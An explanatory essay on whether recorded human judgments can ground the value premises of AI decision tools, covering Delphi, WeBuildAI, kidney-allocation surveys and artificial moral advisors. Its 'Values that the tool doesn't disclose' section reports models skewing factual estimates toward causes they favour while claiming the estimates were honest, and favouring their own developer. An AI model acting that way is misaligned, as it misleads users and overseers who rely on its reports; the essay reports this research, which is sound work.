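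When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an organisation one point for each organisation ranked below it. The participants thought some groups should have more influence than others, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

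Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but it did not in these figures. Choosing at random among the eligible organisations would have lowered the Gini index to 32, so an even distribution alone is a poor test of the system. The system did better than random choice at directing food to poorer areas, which the participants had said they wanted. The test used historical data, and a trial in daily operation was still to come when the study appeared.

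The people who eat the food have the most at stake in a delivery, but they took no part and so had no model or vote. Staff of the recipient organisations stood in for them. The researchers said they left these people out partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and planned to include them later.

### Delphi and the verdicts of a crowd

Delphi is a language model that predicts whether people would approve of an action. It has no list of relevant factors and no fixed subject. A user types a few words and gets a verdict. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

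*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced the system and the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations used to train it. The researchers compiled it from existing datasets without changing the crowdworkers' judgments. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), all of these datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, and several drew largely on a forum there where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The people who made the judgments were mainly educated white Americans.

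In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue for training Delphi on many people's moral judgments. They say that general principles conflict in ordinary cases, as when someone lies to spare a friend's feelings, and that machines handle examples better than abstract rules. They add that learning from many people leaves less room for the researchers' own values, though they concede that they still made some choices themselves, including which datasets to use. Their approach draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in people's judgments of particular cases.

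Delphi matched the crowd's verdict 92.8 per cent of the time on situations from the Norm Bank that it had not seen before. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5 per cent without any examples. The gap is partly due to Delphi having trained on other material from the Norm Bank, which the GPT models had not. When the researchers put sample verdicts in the prompt of GPT-3, an older and weaker model, its score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent, above GPT-4's.

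Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the examples. This suggests that much of its ability came from the text its underlying language model had already been trained on. That text is a second record of human judgments, and nobody selected its writers for their moral judgment.

Correctly predicting a verdict does not establish the deontic premise behind it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which tried to identify the moral theory closest to Delphi's answers, points out that people with opposed theories can agree that killing four people is worse than killing one, but disagree about whether killing the one could ever be acceptable. Similarly, two planning officials may refuse the same tower, one because of its shadow and the other because of the church next door. A model trained only on the refusals would not learn which premise to apply to the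 next tower. Training on the written reasons would help, provided that they are the real ones.

Later versions of Delphi gave less weight to the crowd's judgments. For Delphi+, Jiang and colleagues selected about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and had annotators correct the answers. A hybrid version checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain, and looks for the judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. It scored 3.7 percentage points higher than the original on questions chosen to trip Delphi up, and 2 points lower on the Norm Bank. Users can see which rule or prediction led to a verdict. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi isn't ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

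### How much each system left to the record

| System | Record | What the record decided | What people decided separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | 8,092 choices by 289 online participants | Which patients win a tie | That the number of transplants comes first |
| WeBuildAI | Each participant's own choices | That person's ranking of organisations | Whether the model represents them, each group's share of the vote, and who gets the food |
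| Care-planning agent | One person's stated values and latest answers | A recommendation on resuscitation | Whether to accept it, while they still can |
| Delphi | 1.7 million crowd verdicts | The whole verdict | Which datasets to use and, in the hybrid version, ten rules |

The size of a record of human judgments is a poor guide to how far a council should rely on it. Delphi's record was by far the largest, but a shopkeeper could not find her own views in it, correct it or learn how much weight it gave to her trade. The food charity's records contained only a few dozen answers per person, but each person could inspect the result and reject it.

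A council that wants to derive weights for its street could therefore ask residents to make new choices between stated amounts, fit a model to each resident's choices, and show each of them what their model implies before using it. If it can't reach people individually and has to pool their choices, it should rank the plans twice, once with the strengths as weights and once with their square roots. If the bus lane ranks above the wider pavements both times, the doubtful step from strength to weight probably didn't determine the result. If the order changes, the council needs to ask people how much trade or bus time they would give up to prevent an injury.

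## Testing whether recorded judgments can support an "ought"

If a panel of residents prefers fewer injuries to quicker buses in 75 of 100 choices, the council has learned what the panel prefers, but the tool still needs a premise about what the council ought to pursue. David Hume identified this gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complaining that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be.

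A tool that goes straight from the record to a deontic premise relies on this argument:

- **Premise:** most people on the panel judged that the council ought to reduce injuries.
- **Conclusion:** the council ought to reduce injuries.

The premise doesn't entail the conclusion, though this is easy to miss because almost everyone accepts the conclusion. It is more obvious when the judgment is bad. If most of a panel judged that the council ought to keep poor families out of a new housing scheme, it would not follow that the council ought to do so.

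### The objection to learning values from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply Hume's point to machine learning. They distinguish between values as what people happen to prefer and values as principles that someone can defend, which we learn about in different ways. For example, "Many people find deception to be unethical" describes what people think, while "lying is unethical" guides action. Philosophers disagree about how much Hume's point rules out, so Kim and colleagues adopt Daniel Singer's modest version: no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion.

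Kim and colleagues argue that keeping only the judgments of unbiased people would not avoid the problem, because many biases, such as favouring one's own group, are unconscious, and irrelevant factors sway the moral intuitions of even professional ethicists. Selecting the unbiased judgments also requires a standard. Before a council can remove prejudiced refusals from its planning files, for example, someone has to decide which grounds for refusal are prejudiced, and basing that decision on the same files would be circular.

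Their alternative is to state the ethical principles separately and use data only to check facts. The programmer writes each action as a plan of the form "if the reasons C apply, do A". An ethical principle then yields a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and observation shows whether it is true. Under their generalisation principle, for example, an agent must be able to rationally believe that the following is possible:

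everyone to whom C applies does A, and C still applies to me, and I do A.

Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, even when there is no emergency, because it shortens the trip. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might ignore sirens, and the reason for using them would disappear. A survey of drivers can provide evidence about how they would react, but the principle doesn't come from the survey. The same test applies to a van driver who stops in the bus lane because it is convenient and one short stop won't delay a bus. If every van driver with those reasons stopped there, the buses would be late.

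Kim and colleagues add two more principles. The first requires agents to choose, from the actions that pass the other tests, the one with the greatest total expected utility, meaning benefit minus harm to everyone affected. The second requires them to respect autonomy by rejecting plans they must believe are incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person gives informed consent.

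This approach avoids Hume's gap, but it gives a planning tool little help in setting weights. The council can use the generalisation and autonomy principles to rule out a plan, but not to decide how many minutes of bus time are worth one injury. It can use the utility principle to compare plans only after someone has decided how much utility each effect has. Kim and colleagues also mention maximising the welfare of the worst-off person instead of total welfare, and choosing between these is a value judgment. They illustrate their three principles but don't try to prove them. A tool built this way no longer derives its basic value premises, because it or its designer has taken a position on them.

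### The criticism of Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise Delphi, a language model trained to predict crowd verdicts on everyday actions. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captures what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that the answer "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever the developers intended. A description would be more like "70 per cent of the people we asked disapproved".

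They argue that such a model at best reproduces what a poll of the same population would have found at the time. The accuracy that *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports therefore measures agreement with a particular crowd. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* similarly found that Delphi's moral principles mirror those associated with the demographic groups that annotated its data.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. When people at a contest guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the true weight, but anyone could check that on a scale, and there is no such check for moral questions. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model that treats the average opinion as correct could adopt the prejudice. Most people also once accepted slavery, and opinion changed because some people argued against it. Talat and colleagues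 call deriving norms from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority without letting anyone take part or object. It is also unclear who is responsible for the result, since the crowdworkers have no control over how the model recombines their answers.

These criticisms apply more to Delphi than to deriving an "ought" from recorded judgments in general. A planning tool could report that the panel preferred fewer injuries in 75 of 100 choices, name the official responsible for using that figure, and let residents challenge it. The food charity's participants could already reject the models of their judgments. But even with all these safeguards, there must still be a reason why the panel's choices should count.

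### Three ways to answer the objection

The most direct answer is to add the missing premise, such as "On matters that the law leaves open, the council ought to pursue what its residents judge to be good." Together with a sound record of what the residents judge to be good, this entails an "ought". In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim and colleagues consider a broader premise, "machines ought to have our values". They accept that a premise of this kind completes the argument, but ask what justifies it. The narrower premise is easier to defend, because the residents have to live with the plan and can vote the council out. Similarly, Keeling and a co-author argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that developers should align AI systems in general with principles that come from fair processes, because people in a pluralistic society hold different beliefs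 about value and are owed a justification for systems that affect them.

This answer limits the premise to certain people and certain questions. Residents have some claim to decide what their street is for, but an online panel open to anyone has none, and neither do the Reddit users behind much of Delphi's training data. Councillors who approved a car park ten years ago had authority over the car park, but they did not vote on how to weigh trade against injuries on another street. Authority also doesn't make a judgment correct, since a majority can authorise a bad plan. In *The necessity of information technology assistance*, Mann allows that a community can agree on rules that make decisions legitimate, but warns that it then no longer decides by the merit of what people contribute.

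Another answer is that the record is evidence for a value premise. Rawls used the term "considered judgments" for judgments people make in conditions that favour good judgment, such as when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. If such judgments tend to be right, a record of them can make the premise more credible without proving it, just as several doctors' opinions can support a diagnosis.

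This answer assumes that the judgments can be right. Even if they can, nobody can measure how often they are, whereas a later scan can show whether the doctors were right. Averaging works in the ox example because some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the group shares. Many records also don't meet Rawls's conditions. The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, for example, was quick and left out the cancer patients' prognosis.

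Rawls's own method, reflective equilibrium, is a third possibility. People compare their general principles with their verdicts on particular cases, and revise either until the two agree. Suppose Ben, the shopkeeper, believes that traffic schemes ought never to reduce shops' trade. He also thinks the council was right to close the road outside the school, although a café there lost customers. He can withdraw his approval of the closure or make an exception to his principle for children's safety. If he makes the exception, he has a reason to reconsider his view of the bus lane.

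Hume's gap is less of a problem for Ben here, because when he says "the closure was right", he commits himself to a view about what ought to happen. Other people can accept that "Ben thinks the closure was right" without committing themselves to that view. Software can help by showing Ben where his principles and verdicts conflict. If the software resolves the conflict itself, as the hybrid version of Delphi does, the result may be consistent, but Ben has not endorsed it. Reaching reflective equilibrium therefore takes people's time. Different people may also end up with different principles, and a consistent set of views can still be wrong.

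A council that wants to use a stored record without asking anyone again can close the gap between that record and an "ought" only by adding a premise about authority, which it must then defend. Treating the record as evidence can support a value premise but can't establish it alone. Reflective equilibrium avoids the gap by returning the question to the participants, which means deferring to them rather than deriving an "ought" from the record. Whichever approach the council prefers, it also needs to know whether the record accurately represents people's judgments, and experiments can test that.

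### Did people answer the right question?

A tool that judges whether plans are acceptable needs records of people judging acceptability, but developers often have records of something else. Talat and colleagues found that the examples for Delphi mix moral judgments with other kinds. For example, drinking soy milk when you are allergic to soy is a bad idea, but it isn't immoral. Even the word "should" can refer to someone's desires, their goals or a rule.

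Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a less obvious mismatch in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in blocks of flats and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers, who did not see the rule, said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each of the four categories had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each condition.

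People found fewer violations when they judged directly whether a rule was broken, which would not happen if applying a rule only meant checking facts. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different verdicts on 38 per cent of the meal pictures, and on 63 per cent of those that people disagreed about. Telling the first group about the setting, for instance that the meals should be healthy, did not remove the difference.

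The mismatch also affected software. Models trained on the factual answers reported violations wrongly more often than models trained on direct judgments. Training on the factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the training labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone does harm, whereas misdescribing a picture is just a mistake. That would be an example of inductive risk. The rules were invented and the workers came from one online platform, so the size of the difference may not carry over to planning. The experiment also can't show which group judged better.

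It would be risky to train a planning tool on surveyors' answers to "does this extension take a lot of light from the neighbour?" and then have it refuse every extension that gets a "yes", because officials applying the council's rule might allow some of them. Even a record of the officials' rulings would show only which extensions they thought broke the rule, not whether the council ought to have that rule or make an exception to it. Residents may never have answered that question.

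### Would they give the same answer again?

Most surveys of moral preferences ask each question once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to choose which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

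In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people who had each answered at least 300 questions. Participants gave their own most common answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. A survey that asked about a controversial pair only once would therefore miss a person's usual answer about one time in seven. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

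People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers more often when the two patients were close in priority, according to a model of their other choices. Planning disputes are also most likely to involve close calls, so people's answers may be least stable on the trade-offs that decide those disputes.

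The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The table shows the average results for linear models in the larger study.

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% |
| Different people, all their sessions | 77.7% |
| A fixed rule that never changes, different sessions | 89.3% |

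Even when the answers came from a fixed, perfectly consistent rule, the fitted models disagreed almost 11 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement between one person's models comes from fitting them to a small number of answers. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed only five points more than models of two different people. That comparison understates how much people differ, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had more data.

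Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' judgments, not of a whole panel's average. In a large panel, some people's changes will cancel out other people's, but not if everyone changes their mind for the same reason, such as a serious accident on the street.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasoning behind such choices by interviewing 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Ten let the importance of at least one feature vary with its level, for example by counting it only past a threshold. Some simplified the choice by ignoring features, and others gave each patient points. Four changed a previously stated opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments.

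These interviews cast doubt on the usual models as well as the records. Suppose a resident doesn't mind if the shops lose up to 5 per cent of their trade, but rejects any plan under which they would lose more. A model with one fixed weight for trade counts every percentage point equally, so it will misrepresent this resident however many answers it has. The interviews also show why a changed answer isn't always noise. It makes sense to average the old and new answers if someone changed their answer because of a passing mood, but if they have found a better reason, the new answer should replace the old one.

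Twenty people are too few to estimate how common each way of deciding is. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and seventeen wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Keswani and colleagues argue that matching people's verdicts isn't enough if the model reaches them by a process those people would not recognise.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

Some systems, such as the planning prototypes with simulated residents, use a language model's answers in place of a survey of residents. To show that these answers represent anyone, developers have to compare them with real people's answers.

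In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model was then given each transcript and answered a long social survey as that person. The models matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. The participants matched about 81 per cent of their own answers when they took the survey again two weeks later. Dividing 69 by 81 gives 85 per cent, the figure people usually quote for this study. It is a fair measure of how close the models came to what was achievable, but it doesn't mean that 85 per cent of their answers were correct.

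*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) later found less encouraging results. It compared people's answers with those of models built from detailed data about each person, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their model's was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models' answers also varied less than people's did. These results may differ from the earlier study's partly because a model can match many of a person's answers by giving the most common ones, while correlation measures how well it distinguishes one person from another.

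If a council wants to know how shopkeepers' views differ from those of people on the side streets, models whose answers vary too little will make the two groups look more alike than they are. The match rate of Sim and colleagues' care-planning agent also overstated how well it distinguished between people, because always giving the most common answer to each scenario would have matched almost as often.

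Models can do better on a narrow task when they have many answers from the same person. In the repeated kidney surveys, models of individual participants were 89 per cent accurate on average in the larger study. But those models learned from hundreds of choices about kidneys, and they can't predict what the same people think about a bus lane. Simulated residents based only on someone's age, job and address use much less information. Their approval of a plan isn't evidence of public support until someone has compared their answers with those of real residents on similar questions.

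### Mann's condition for deciding on someone's behalf

A model that passed all these tests and could predict what Ben thinks today might still be wrong about what he would think after hearing his neighbours. Mann points out that people discuss plans partly to change one another's minds.

Mann's condition for deciding on behalf of others is that the decision follow from how they would have judged the matter. This is hard for a program to meet, because people would have to explain the basis of their judgments in enough detail for someone to code it, and the program would have to update that basis whenever a discussion changed it. Otherwise, someone with enough power would have to define the common good and override everyone who disagrees. Mann asks whether an AI tool could follow a discussion and keep an accurate model of every participant, but leaves the question open.

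Ben's form shows why the update matters. His original weights put him slightly against the lane. Suppose the discussion persuades him to lower the weight of trade from 0.7 to 0.5 and raise that of injuries from 0.2 to 0.4. His score becomes 0.072 + 0.240 − 0.200 = 0.112, so he now favours the lane. A tool using last month's weights would still count him as opposed, even though it had recorded those weights accurately.

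Language models make part of Mann's question easier to answer. A model can read a transcript of the discussion and estimate how Ben's weights have changed, but the council can find out whether the estimate is right only by asking Ben or checking the model on similar people. Tessler and colleagues ran a similar check on the Habermas Machine, in which the model predicted how participants would rank the statements and the participants then ranked them themselves.

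Elected councillors may not meet Mann's condition either, since they decide for thousands of people whose reasoning they don't know, but voters gave them the authority to decide and can remove them. A tool has no such mandate, so it has to meet Mann's condition or leave the decision to someone with a mandate. His condition also needs a limit, because people can change their minds under social pressure as well as for good reasons. The council should therefore ask for people's views privately after the discussion and compare them with what they said before.

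### Tests before using the record

A council should apply these tests to each kind of judgment it wants to derive. If the record fails any of the first three, the tool should not derive a value premise from it. If it fails only a later test, the council should ask the people concerned for that judgment.

1. **Stated premise.** Someone with authority over the plan has written down why these judgments should guide it, and will defend that reason in public. "The data were available" fails.
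2. **Right people.** The people who made the judgments are the people the stated premise refers to, including small groups that the plan would affect.
3. **Right question.** They judged what ought to happen, or how much it matters. Labels of fact fail, and so do rulings on whether a plan broke an existing rule.
4. **Same answer later.** A sample answers the same questions again after two weeks. The record passes if the second set of answers puts the plans in the same order.
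5. **Recognisable model.** People see what the model implies about their values, including any thresholds it has missed, and most of them accept it. The council publishes the rejection rate for each group.
6. **Better than a crude guess.** On answers the model has not seen, it predicts individuals better than a rule that always gives the most common answer, and almost as well as their own earlier answers do. It has to pass separately for each affected group.
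7. **Still right after discussion.** A random sample discusses the plan and then judges it privately. The tool passes if its verdict on their behalf matches the one they reach.
8. **Open to challenge.** Anyone whose judgment the tool claims to represent can see it, correct it or withdraw it, and a named official has to answer for how the tool uses it.

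## Letting the tool take a position on value questions

If a record fails these tests, the council can ask the people concerned, but some can't answer and others may give answers that the council shouldn't act on. A tool could then supply its own value premise, for instance that an injury in fifty years ought to count as much as one next year, without basing it on any participant's entry or any recorded judgment.

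### The case for asserting a value premise

Suppose the plan for the bus lane includes a stop outside a hostel for homeless people, and several residents write that the council ought to keep the hostel's guests off the shopping street. A tool that only defers would put this on the form as a deontic premise, collect weights for it and add the results to the verdicts. If enough residents shared the prejudice, their weights could determine where the stop goes. A tool with its own value premise could exclude the argument.

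People also fall short of standards they accept. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) points out that people miss relevant facts, let bias distort their judgments and fail to act on the judgments they reach. For example, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, even though they caused more illness and death. Similarly, a council might react to one dramatic crash but tolerate six ordinary injuries a year.

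Future residents cannot attend the meeting, so their interests count only as much as present participants choose. Some protections, such as the blind neighbour's crossing, also seem too important to depend on a vote. Giubilini and Savulescu note that liberal societies enforce principles such as tolerance and the protection of life whether or not everyone accepts them.

A tool that gives no verdict can favour the status quo. If nobody decides on the lane, the street stays as it is and the injuries continue. People who think the council ought to prevent them won't see that as neutral.

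These arguments show that deferring can go badly wrong, but a council has other ways to correct the problem. It can exclude the argument about the hostel under a published rule, appoint someone to enter scores on behalf of future residents, and take its constraints from the law. It can also list "leave the street as it is" as a plan that participants have to score like any other. A named person is then responsible for each premise. The case for letting the tool take a position is stronger for small applications, where a council may have no time to appoint anyone.

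A tool that takes positions might also worsen the bias towards the status quo. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. The models also had a systematic yes–no bias, which people did not. A council should therefore ask the tool both whether to create the lane and whether to leave the street alone, and check that the answers are consistent.

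### An adviser with the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that would tell people what they morally ought to do. They base it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, their artificial moral advisor starts from the user's own values. The user either enters moral criteria or answers questions that the software uses to infer them. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they meet those criteria. Someone who cares about animal welfare, for example, would get a list of restaurants that serve no factory-farmed meat.

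Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor mostly defers to its users' principles, since its advice can always take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It takes a position in two ways. Moral experts would install "moral filters" that limit which principles it accepts, for example by stopping it from advising anyone to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that it will lead users towards better principles, and describe it as an advisor "and perhaps even persuader".

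They concede that killing or stealing is sometimes justified, and that the filters would make the software unreliable in those cases. They argue that such cases are rare and that users can ignore the advice. That is reasonable when one person is choosing a restaurant. But if a council follows the tool's advice on the bus lane, Ben will have the lane outside his shop even if he disagrees with the advice.

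It is also unclear which experts should set the filters. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. The ethicist rated how strongly each of four duties applied in each training case and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained those verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A panel that set filters for a planning tool would need a method for settling its disagreements, and choosing that method is a further value judgment.

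Advice that a user finds wrong can still be useful. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a user who accepts utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. The software tells this user to give away most of their income. The user might decide to give more than before, or might reject utilitarianism as too demanding. In either case, the advice prompts reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. This works only if the user examines the advice instead of just following it.

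### What good ratings show

People often rate moral advice from machines highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by undergraduates and by the language model GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated the model's reasoning higher on qualities such as intelligence and trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as more trustworthy and correct than advice from either a representative sample of people or the Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

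Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that some of the columns in the GPT-4o study may predate the model's training cutoff. They used twenty dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so it would match his style. Their 187 participants included business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. Average usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between Appiah and the model. When participants had to choose between the two replies, they chose the model's 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could be due to chance.

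These studies are good evidence that a language model can write moral advice that thoughtful readers find useful. They can't show that the advice is right, because there is no agreed answer to check it against. Readers may also be responding to how the advice is written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites research showing that a machine's voice can affect whether people follow its ethical recommendations.

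High ratings for single answers also don't measure whether a tool answers consistently. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two 2024 models a thousand times each whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent of the time, so two people with the same question could easily have received opposite advice. The other model, o1-mini, answered yes 99.2 per cent of the time. A council that updated its tool between two applications could therefore change its policy without anyone deciding to.

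The letters in the Ethicist studies also came from people who wanted advice about their own lives. In a planning dispute, the person who finds the advice useful may not be the one who is harmed if it is followed.

### Legitimacy and reasonable disagreement

Schuster and Kilov distinguish two kinds of reason for accepting a decision one disagrees with. A patient may accept a surgeon's judgment because the surgeon probably knows better, which is an epistemic reason. Even if the wrong candidate won, a voter may accept an election result because the procedure was fair, which is a political reason. They argue that today's main methods of giving AI systems values provide neither kind of reason on morally controversial questions. These methods include learning from crowds' judgments and training on people's ratings of answers or on a written list of principles.

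The argument concerns reasonable disagreement, which is disagreement between people whose moral views are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and individual rights. Ana and Ben disagree in this way about how much trade matters. The residents who want the hostel's guests off the street probably don't hold such views, so the argument protects their premise less.

Scale makes the problem worse. A driver who saves himself by swerving into a pedestrian makes one choice, but if every self-driving car did the same, the transport system would consistently favour passengers over pedestrians. Similarly, a planning official who favours shops affects only the applications they handle, but if a hundred councils used a tool with that preference, it would affect applications in all of them. Schuster and Kilov argue that an AI system working on such a scale is a form of governance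 and must meet the same standards of legitimacy as other forms.

A defender of the tool can reply that officials also take positions on questions nobody has voted on, and that any decision about the street will go against someone. The council could also vote to adopt the tool's value premises, publish them, and later repeal them if it chose. That would give Ben a political reason to accept the result, but the premises would then be the council's own, and the tool would only be applying them.

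Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, sorts government decisions into three types to work out which ones AI can help with. The first would include checking a loft conversion against fixed rules, and the second would include setting a technical standard from complex evidence. Caputo expects AI to help with both. The third type consists of trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree even when they accept the same science, such as how much lost trade the council should accept to prevent an injury. Caputo argues that these decisions need democratic legitimacy, which no technical system can supply. Presenting them as settled by a system risks "values laundering", which means hiding a moral choice behind an appearance of algorithmic neutrality. A planning tool would do this if it reported that "Option B is optimal" for the street without showing how it had weighed trade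 against injuries.

Caputo thinks AI should clarify such choices instead of making them, for example by showing who would gain and who would lose. A tool that prints its value premise next to its verdict avoids the charge of laundering only if that premise actually produced the verdict, and the objection about legitimacy still applies. Human advisers can launder values too, and Caputo notes that scholars have described scientific advice to governments in similar terms.

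### Values that the tool doesn't disclose

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that a language model's values can affect its answers to factual questions without the model telling the user. In one test, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also says that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly stating that the estimate was honest, according to a summary of its reasoning.

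In another test, closer to ordinary use, the user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, which develops them, than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer. Betley and colleagues warn that the biases were often small and some of the tasks were artificial. They also warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they designed most of the tests using Claude models.

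Unstated value judgments could affect a planning tool's forecasts in the same way. If a model is biased towards public transport, it might slightly underestimate lost trade, and participants who entered their own weights would still be relying on that estimate. Forbidding the tool to make recommendations would not prevent this.

The best reply is that people have hidden values too, and software is easier to test. The council can run the same planning file many times and change one detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether the bus company or a residents' group proposed the lane. If the forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, that detail is affecting them. Instructions alone don't reliably fix this. When Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers fairly, one stopped favouring answers labelled as coming from certain models, but another did not. Testing also misses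 hidden values when nobody thinks to change the detail that would reveal them.

### Losing practice in judging

Even a tool with sound and fully disclosed values could leave people less able to judge for themselves. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting", which means facing a major, often irreversible choice while understanding which alternatives it will close off. People can also drift into a future through small steps, or come under pressure to adopt new values. Ji argues that AI can create an "illusion of opting", in which people still appear to choose but become less able to form, question and revise their own aims. This happens if a system ranks the options by a standard that nobody examines and people accept the top-ranked option.

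The danger is greater for decisions that can't be reversed, such as demolishing a neighbourhood, than for ones like adding a bus lane, which a council could remove after a year. If a tool's ranking of redevelopment plans leaves out repairing the old houses, residents could choose freely from the list without ever considering whether they wanted to stay. Ji adds that the danger is greatest for people with few other sources of advice and little room for error.

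*Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related point that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. For example, a councillor could present an excellent argument from the tool but be unable to answer questions about it.

Ji makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how much practice people lose. Ji acknowledges that teachers, families and institutions also shape what people want. Good advice can also improve someone's judgment, and Giubilini and Savulescu expect their advisor to do this by suggesting values that users hadn't considered. A council could test whether a tool weakens or improves councillors' judgment by asking them to assess an unfamiliar plan without it, once before they start using it and again a year later. Ji also asks institutions to keep durable records of the assumptions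 and values behind recommendations and to let people revisit decisions. This would help a council trace a mistake even if nobody's judgment had declined.

### How far machine advice moves people

A machine's moral advice can influence people even if they don't trust it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early experiment with the chatbot, found that the advice affected users' moral judgments even though it was inconsistent. In another experiment, described in Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, a language model influenced people more than they realised. Asking participants whether the tool swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out if it did.

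People's reluctance to use AI for moral advice also weakens once they read the advice. In a second study of 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that participants preferred a human adviser in 72.6 per cent of choices when they had seen only the dilemma. When they could read both replies, they preferred the human's in 53.2 per cent of choices with the sources labelled and 46.3 per cent without, so labelling made less difference than reading the advice.

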